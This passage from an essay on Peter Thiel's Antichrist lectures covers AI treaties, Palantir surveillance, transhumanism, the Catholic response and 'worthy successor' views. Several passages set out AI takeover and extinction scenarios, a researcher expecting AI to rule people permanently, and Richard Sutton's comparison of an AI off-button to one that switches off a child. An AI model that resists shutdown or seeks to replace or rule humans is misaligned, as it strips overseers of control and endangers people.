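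Thiel can answer that people can list a danger without giving it much weight, and he has some evidence. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom imagined a technology so destructive and so easy to make that a few people could devastate civilisation. He argued that only extremely effective policing and stronger global governance would protect a world that had discovered it, and he sketched a system in which everyone wears a device that records them. He discussed the risk of tyranny and did not recommend building the system now. But the paper shows why Thiel is nervous, because anyone who thinks one mistake could kill everybody will find it hard to say which controls are too strict.

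### Treaties and world states

Most proposals for controlling AI stop well short of a world government. According to Gizmodo, Yudkowsky wrote in The Atlantic that humanity should stop the race "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient ways of building AI and want governments to be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

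That is a severe treaty, but the countries that signed it would keep their own armies, courts, taxes and elections. Other proposals are milder. In September 2026, according to Tuddenham, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian who introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas, argues more generally that nations can give up some of their sovereignty and form a union without creating a centralised world state. He makes this argument in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025), an essay first published some months before the interview.

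Thiel's best reply is that a treaty strong enough to work might not stay a treaty. Countries can leave ordinary treaties. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and the world lived with it. Yudkowsky and Soares could not accept a similar outcome with superintelligent AI, because they think a single such system, built anywhere, would kill everyone. Their treaty would have to bind countries that never signed it. It would also have to become more intrusive as programmers learned to do more with fewer chips, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware.

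Safeguards could limit this pressure. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could watch factories and large data centres instead of private citizens, much as they now watch uranium. Rival governments could share control of the inspections so that none could turn them against the others. These safeguards might fail, but Thiel has not shown that they would. He treats the step from a strict treaty to a permanent dictatorship as if it needed little explanation, although he complains that Solovyov and Benson never explained how their Antichrists took power.

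### Palantir and self-interest

Douthat told Thiel that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order on the world would "maybe be using the tools that you are building". Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." D'Ancona, who quotes the exchange, thinks Thiel did not answer the point.

Palantir's software lets governments combine large amounts of data about people, and both Bostrom and Caplan say surveillance could make a tyranny last. Smiley (2026), who attended the Nashville lectures, argues in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel's wealth, influence and surveillance technology make him a good candidate for the Antichrist. In *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Michaelson recalls that Thiel wrote in 2004 of secretly coordinating the world's intelligence services as the path to "a truly global pax Americana".

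Thiel could argue in defence that a tool that helps the United States and its allies resist China may keep the world divided among several powers, which is what he wants from a katechon. Palantir also says that its customers control their own data and that its software records who has looked at what. But those records help only while someone independent can read them. By Thiel's own account, the United States could become the Antichrist as easily as the katechon, and if it did, it would already have Palantir's software.

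The other charge is that the theory suits Thiel's investments. He has money in AI and defence companies, and Lichtenberg describes Thiel's Antichrist as a composite of everyone who would constrain his portfolio. Thiel did little to dispel this suspicion when he joked to Robinson that taxes in a world state would be high because it would be "like East Germany, with no escape".

Lonsdale replies that Thiel deserves a hearing because he saw the importance of Facebook and Trump before most people did. He also argues that old religious models can help us think about new dangers, since we can start with a simple model, find out where it is wrong and improve it. This is a reasonable defence of using the Bible to think about politics, but Lonsdale does not address the conflict of interest. A venture capitalist can be wrong about most companies and still get rich from a few, so Thiel's record is weak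 evidence that any one prediction is right. If the Antichrist is a model to be tested, Thiel should say what evidence would make him give it up.

Pointing to self-interest can't settle the question, because Amodei, Altman and Musk run AI companies too, and might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Lichtenberg objects, more convincingly, that the theory makes compromise difficult. Two people can bargain over a carbon price or a safety test, but not if one believes the other is preparing the way for the Antichrist.

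### Objections from theology

Yudkowsky responded to the lectures by deferring to the churches. In a statement quoted by Newser, he said he understood that authorities in several denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

Palaver objects mainly to the katechon. He thinks that it belongs to an older kind of religion, in which rulers use some violence to prevent worse violence, and that Christians should not treat it as holy. He credits Thiel with seeing that a katechon can turn into the Antichrist, but says Thiel is still "too much focused" on finding a political protector. According to Palaver, Girard came to believe that people who refuse to retaliate do more to delay the apocalypse than empires do.

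Thiel and Wolfe's choice between Antichrist and Armageddon is also hard to find in the Bible. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, says that Paul and John would have answered "both", since the Antichrist causes Armageddon and is destroyed there. Michaelson objects to Thiel's use of "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan. In 1 Thessalonians, the people who say these words are complacent, while the faithful expect disaster. Safety campaigners also predict disaster, so they look more like the faithful.

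Thiel could reply that the complacency comes later, once a frightened public has accepted a world state and believes the danger is over. That fits the verse fairly well, though Paul does not mention a world state there. But the political argument doesn't depend on the verse, since an atheist can worry about permanent dictatorship for the reasons Caplan gives.

### An example with numbers

Some invented figures show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that over the next century, with no global regime for dangerous technologies, there is a 10% chance of human extinction and a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. Tyranny is possible even without a regime because a country or company that won a race to build powerful AI might use it to rule everyone else. Suppose a regime would halve the risk of extinction. For simplicity, treat the two outcomes as equally bad and assume that only one can happen.

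| Invented probabilities | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Regime, as a supporter might see it | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Regime, as Thiel might see it | 5% | 12% | 17% |

In this example, the supporter and Thiel agree about how dangerous the technology is and how well the regime would work. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much the regime would add to the risk of tyranny. The regime removes five percentage points of extinction risk, so it does more good than harm only if it adds fewer than five points of tyranny risk, which here means keeping the chance of permanent tyranny below 8%.

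How much extra risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how likely extinction is without a regime. If that chance were only 1%, halving it would justify at most half a percentage point of extra tyranny risk. In 2024 Thiel compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s, which suggests that he expects an AI treaty to prevent very little. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result of carrying on as we are. If the chance were 90% and a treaty halved it, the treaty would be worth having even if it added 40 percentage points of tyranny risk.

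Researchers often publish estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. Thiel's case depends on how much a treaty would raise the chance of tyranny, and estimates of that are much harder to find. Past arms-control treaties suggest that the increase would be small, since none has led to a world government. But they did not have to prevent every violation, as Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would.

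## Thiel's pause over whether humanity should endure

Thiel's case against a world state assumes that humanity has a future worth protecting, but the best-known moment of the interview made many people wonder whether he believes that. Heer quotes the exchange in full. Douthat said that a number of people in AI hope to use it to escape our "mortal flesh", either by creating a successor species or by merging mind and machine. He then asked together whether this was irrelevant fantasy, hype, a way to raise money or delusion, and whether Thiel worried about it. Thiel answered, "Um, yeah."

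Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat told him he was hesitating. "Well, I don't know," Thiel replied, and began a sentence twice without finishing it. When Douthat remarked on the length of the pause, Thiel said there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, and added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems." He then talked about ending death.

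Many people saw only part of the exchange. Complex put the hesitation in its headline and ended its account at "Yes", leaving out the sentence about solving problems. Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025) reports that Thiel said he wasn't "opposed to that", a much colder answer than the one Heer quotes.

The episode had more than 180,000 views on YouTube within four days, according to Know Your Meme. One post on X joked about an interviewer who asks "tricky gotchas" such as whether you hope the human race continues to exist, and gained over 48,000 likes in a day. Other users mocked Thiel's flushed face or edited him into memes. A more serious post described Douthat as realising that his allies on the right wanted to see the birth of a "machine god", though that phrase was Douthat's own, from his question about hype.

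### What Thiel did and didn't answer

The exchange runs together three questions that need separate answers:

- **Should humans avoid extinction?** Thiel said yes.
- **Should the human body stay as it is?** He did not answer this directly, but his next remarks show that he thinks it should change a great deal.
- **May AI successors replace us?** Douthat began with this subject, and Thiel never gave a clear answer. His "Um, yeah" may have meant that he worries about it, or he may only have been playing for time.

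On the second question, Thiel is an ambitious transhumanist. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* illustrates the transhumanist hope with a 2006 essay by Bostrom, which asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday, when they feel stronger than ever and have invented art forms that depend on mental abilities nobody has today. Thiel told Douthat that changing one's clothes or sex organs was too small a transformation. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes him as wanting people to be able to transform their hearts and minds as well as the "whole body".

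Thiel has long objected to death. In a 2009 essay he rejected "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual", and in 2014 he said he was taking human growth hormone in the hope of living to 120. His venture firm, Founders Fund, invested early in Halcyon Molecular, which aimed to defeat ageing through better gene sequencing and went bankrupt in 2012. *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he’s signed up to be cryogenically preserved* (Mollman, 2023) describes these episodes and a newer remark that humanity hasn't "even tried" to conquer death. Thiel sees this as another case of stagnation. He told Douthat that patients with fatal diseases, and the researchers working on those diseases, could take many more risks.

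He has also signed up for cryonics, in which a company cools a body to a very low temperature after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. Nobody has revived a person this way, and Clive Coen, a neuroscientist at King's College London, calls it "a hopeless aspiration". Thiel told the journalist Bari Weiss in 2023 that he thought of signing up as "an ideological statement" and wasn't convinced the method worked.

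The interest goes back at least to his time at PayPal. *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?* (Mohler, 2025) quotes Thiel's story of taking the whole company in 1999 or 2000 to a "freezing party", where the sellers offered to preserve the full body or just the head.

Mind uploading is a different proposal, in which a computer would copy the structure of a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind as software. Thiel told Douthat, "I'd rather have my body," and said he didn't want a mere program that simulated him.

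Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, gives a reason to agree with Thiel. Someone could run the same upload of your mind on two computers, one in France and one in China. Both copies would remember being you, but you can't be in two places at once, so it seems that neither is you. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, answer that this matters less than we suppose. They argue that a copy with all your memories and plans may preserve everything worth caring about in survival, but this evidently doesn't console Thiel.

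### People who welcome successors

Some people in AI would answer the third question with a plain yes. The month of the interview, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He told a reporter it was about a "posthuman transition", not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity", according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to build an intelligence so capable and valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life.

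The philosopher Derek Shiller has made one of the more careful arguments for this view. Resources are finite, and those we use might one day support artificial creatures with better lives than ours. He concludes that we should then choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones, and let our species end. The argument depends on treating the happiness of beings who don't yet exist as a reason to create them. People who think morality mainly concerns those who already exist, or who will exist anyway, can accept Shiller's factual claims and reject his conclusion.

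Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, also compares AIs to children, and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who misbehaves. When a writer asked him about AIs that decided to wipe us out, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Yet parents who accept that their children will outlive them don't usually accept being killed by them.

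It isn't always clear who belongs to this camp. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk also urges people to have more babies, which would be odd if he hoped for our replacement.

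Others expect humans to lose control to AI but don't welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a researcher at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he feared extinction more.

Torres finds no sign that Thiel wants AI to replace us, but still calls him a "pro-extinctionist". Torres distinguishes between our species dying out and its dying out without successors. Many transhumanists count their posthuman descendants as "humanity", so they can promise to prevent human extinction while working towards a world without *Homo sapiens*. This is a fair warning about the word "humanity", and it also applies to the usual definition of existential risk, because "humanity's prospects" may include those of beings very unlike us.

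The charge against Thiel needs a further step, though, because a man who lived for 300 years in a repaired body would still be the same man, and his neighbours could go on living and dying as before. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres replies that this coexistence would end, since posthumans would run the world and see ordinary people as a waste of resources. That might happen, but it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and Thiel can reject it without contradicting himself.

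Torres's category of pro-extinctionists is also very broad. It includes Yudkowsky, who once said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another. Thiel calls Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist, so if the label fits both men, it is little help in predicting what either would do.

### Four readings of the pause

Heer thinks Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species and want to leave it behind. As evidence he lists their interest in cryonics, libertarian settlements at sea, colonies on Mars and AI. Thiel does care about escape, and he objects to a world state partly because nobody could flee from one. But people who move to Mars are still human, and Thiel said he wanted "us" to solve these problems. Heer would presumably answer that "us" means the rich. The exchange leaves that unclear, because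 Thiel did not say who would get an immortal body or who would pay for it.

Mike Brock, a former technology executive, goes further in Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*. He says that Thiel "loves ideas more than people" and hesitated because he was weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction. This is a guess about Thiel's thoughts, and none of the words Heer quotes support it. Brock has better evidence for his wider complaint that Thiel is detached. Elsewhere in the interview, Thiel recalled reasoning in 2016 that nobody would be mad at him for supporting Trump if Trump lost. That is a cold way to think about an election, but it isn't evidence of how Thiel thinks about extinction.

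In Commonweal, Stern attributes Thiel's silence to a "particularly zealous faith in progress" rather than a wish for humanity to die out. He still criticizes investors like Thiel, who he thinks treat the human condition as a problem for technology to solve and expect humanity to make way. Stern's reading fits Thiel's words well. Thiel said humanity should survive, immediately turned to the problems he wanted solved, and spent the next part of the conversation on death.

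The most charitable explanation is that Douthat's question was ambiguous. He had just been talking about successor species and mergers with machines, so "endure" could have meant either avoiding extinction or staying as we are. Someone who wants to change the whole body can't simply say yes to the second. Thiel answered in one word once Douthat asked only about survival.

This explanation is probably right, if incomplete, and is compatible with Stern's reading. The pause still has some meaning, because most people would have said "yes, of course" before adding qualifications, whereas Thiel thought of the qualifications first. But a few seconds of stammering are poor evidence of anyone's philosophy, particularly as he also paused when Douthat asked about building tools for the Antichrist. His remarks about bodies, freezing and uploading are much better evidence.

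### Grace or machines

Douthat objected to Thiel's hopes on Christian grounds. He said that in Christianity God does the transforming, and that a person who attempts it alone "with a bunch of machines" is likely to end up "a dystopian character". Stonestreet and Morris agree in *Transumanism is a Christian Heresy (and a False Gospel)*, writing that Christians share the longing to live forever but should expect eternal life from God, not from their own ingenuity.

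Stonestreet and Morris also accuse Thiel of reviving Gnosticism, an ancient heresy, by assuming that the true self is a mind that can be separated from the body. That is a reasonable criticism of people who hope to upload themselves, but Thiel told Douthat he would rather keep his body.

Thiel told Douthat that orthodox Christians should find transhumanism too timid, because Christianity asks people to transform the soul as well as the body, and transhumanism changes only the body. He had said much the same in an earlier interview quoted by The American Conservative, where he argued that a fixed human nature is a classical idea and that the word "nature" never occurs in the Old Testament. But Christians have believed in a human nature for most of their history. Paul uses the Greek word for nature several times in the New Testament, and Thomas Aquinas taught that grace perfects nature and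 does not destroy it.

Thiel has a stronger case about how much is supposed to change. Paul tells the Corinthians that "we shall all be changed" and that the dead will rise with imperishable bodies. Thiel and Douthat agree that Christianity promises a new body as well as a new soul, but they differ over who can provide it. The objection applies when someone offers a longer life as a form of salvation, not to every machine that postpones death, since Christians have built hospitals for centuries. Thiel comes close to this when he describes science as competing with the Church. In a passage Mohler quotes, he says that science could not have succeeded without also promising a physical resurrection.

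Catholic criticism sharpened when Thiel took his lectures to Rome in March 2026. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Trinity College Dublin, told RTÉ that he saw in Thiel's ideas "a substitution of the divine by technology". According to Bove, Avvenire, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops' conference, wrote that Thiel "does not believe humanity can be redeemed" and that he would replace democracy with the rule of a "superplutocracy".

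The line about redemption is too strong as a criticism of what Thiel told Douthat, since Thiel said that people need to transform their souls. It is a better criticism of his politics, in which he expects violence and looks for a power to restrain it. Avvenire also complained that his description of the Antichrist fits anyone who puts limits on progress.

Limits are an important theme of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a letter setting out a pope's teaching). Thiel later accused Leo of exploiting fears of AI. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

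Leo writes that AI is not inherently evil but is never neutral. He wants to "disarm" it, which means freeing it from uses that dominate, exclude or kill people. Christopher Hale, who once ran Catholic outreach for Barack Obama, calls this a "middle road" in *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026). Some traditionalist Catholics had hoped for an outright condemnation. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch and asked for the Church's help.

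The letter is much firmer about replacing people. The Vatican's summary of one passage says that humanity "in all its grandeur and woundedness must never be replaced or surpassed". "Replaced" rules out Faggella's worthy successor, and "surpassed" seems to rule out Thiel's transformed human too, even though Thiel wants to keep his body. Hale points to two other paragraphs as the letter's strongest criticism of Silicon Valley. In one, Leo says that people learn the fullness of their humanity through their limits and should not treat those limits as something to overcome. In the other, he recommends "the art of wasting time" with family, neighbours and strangers.

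Thiel could fairly ask which limits Leo means. Smallpox was once a limit on human life, and few Christians regret its eradication. A treatment that slowed ageing would be harder to classify, since it might also prevent cancer and dementia in the patients whose lives it extended. Even the 120 years Thiel hoped for in 2014 are within the present human range, because Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997, lived to 122.
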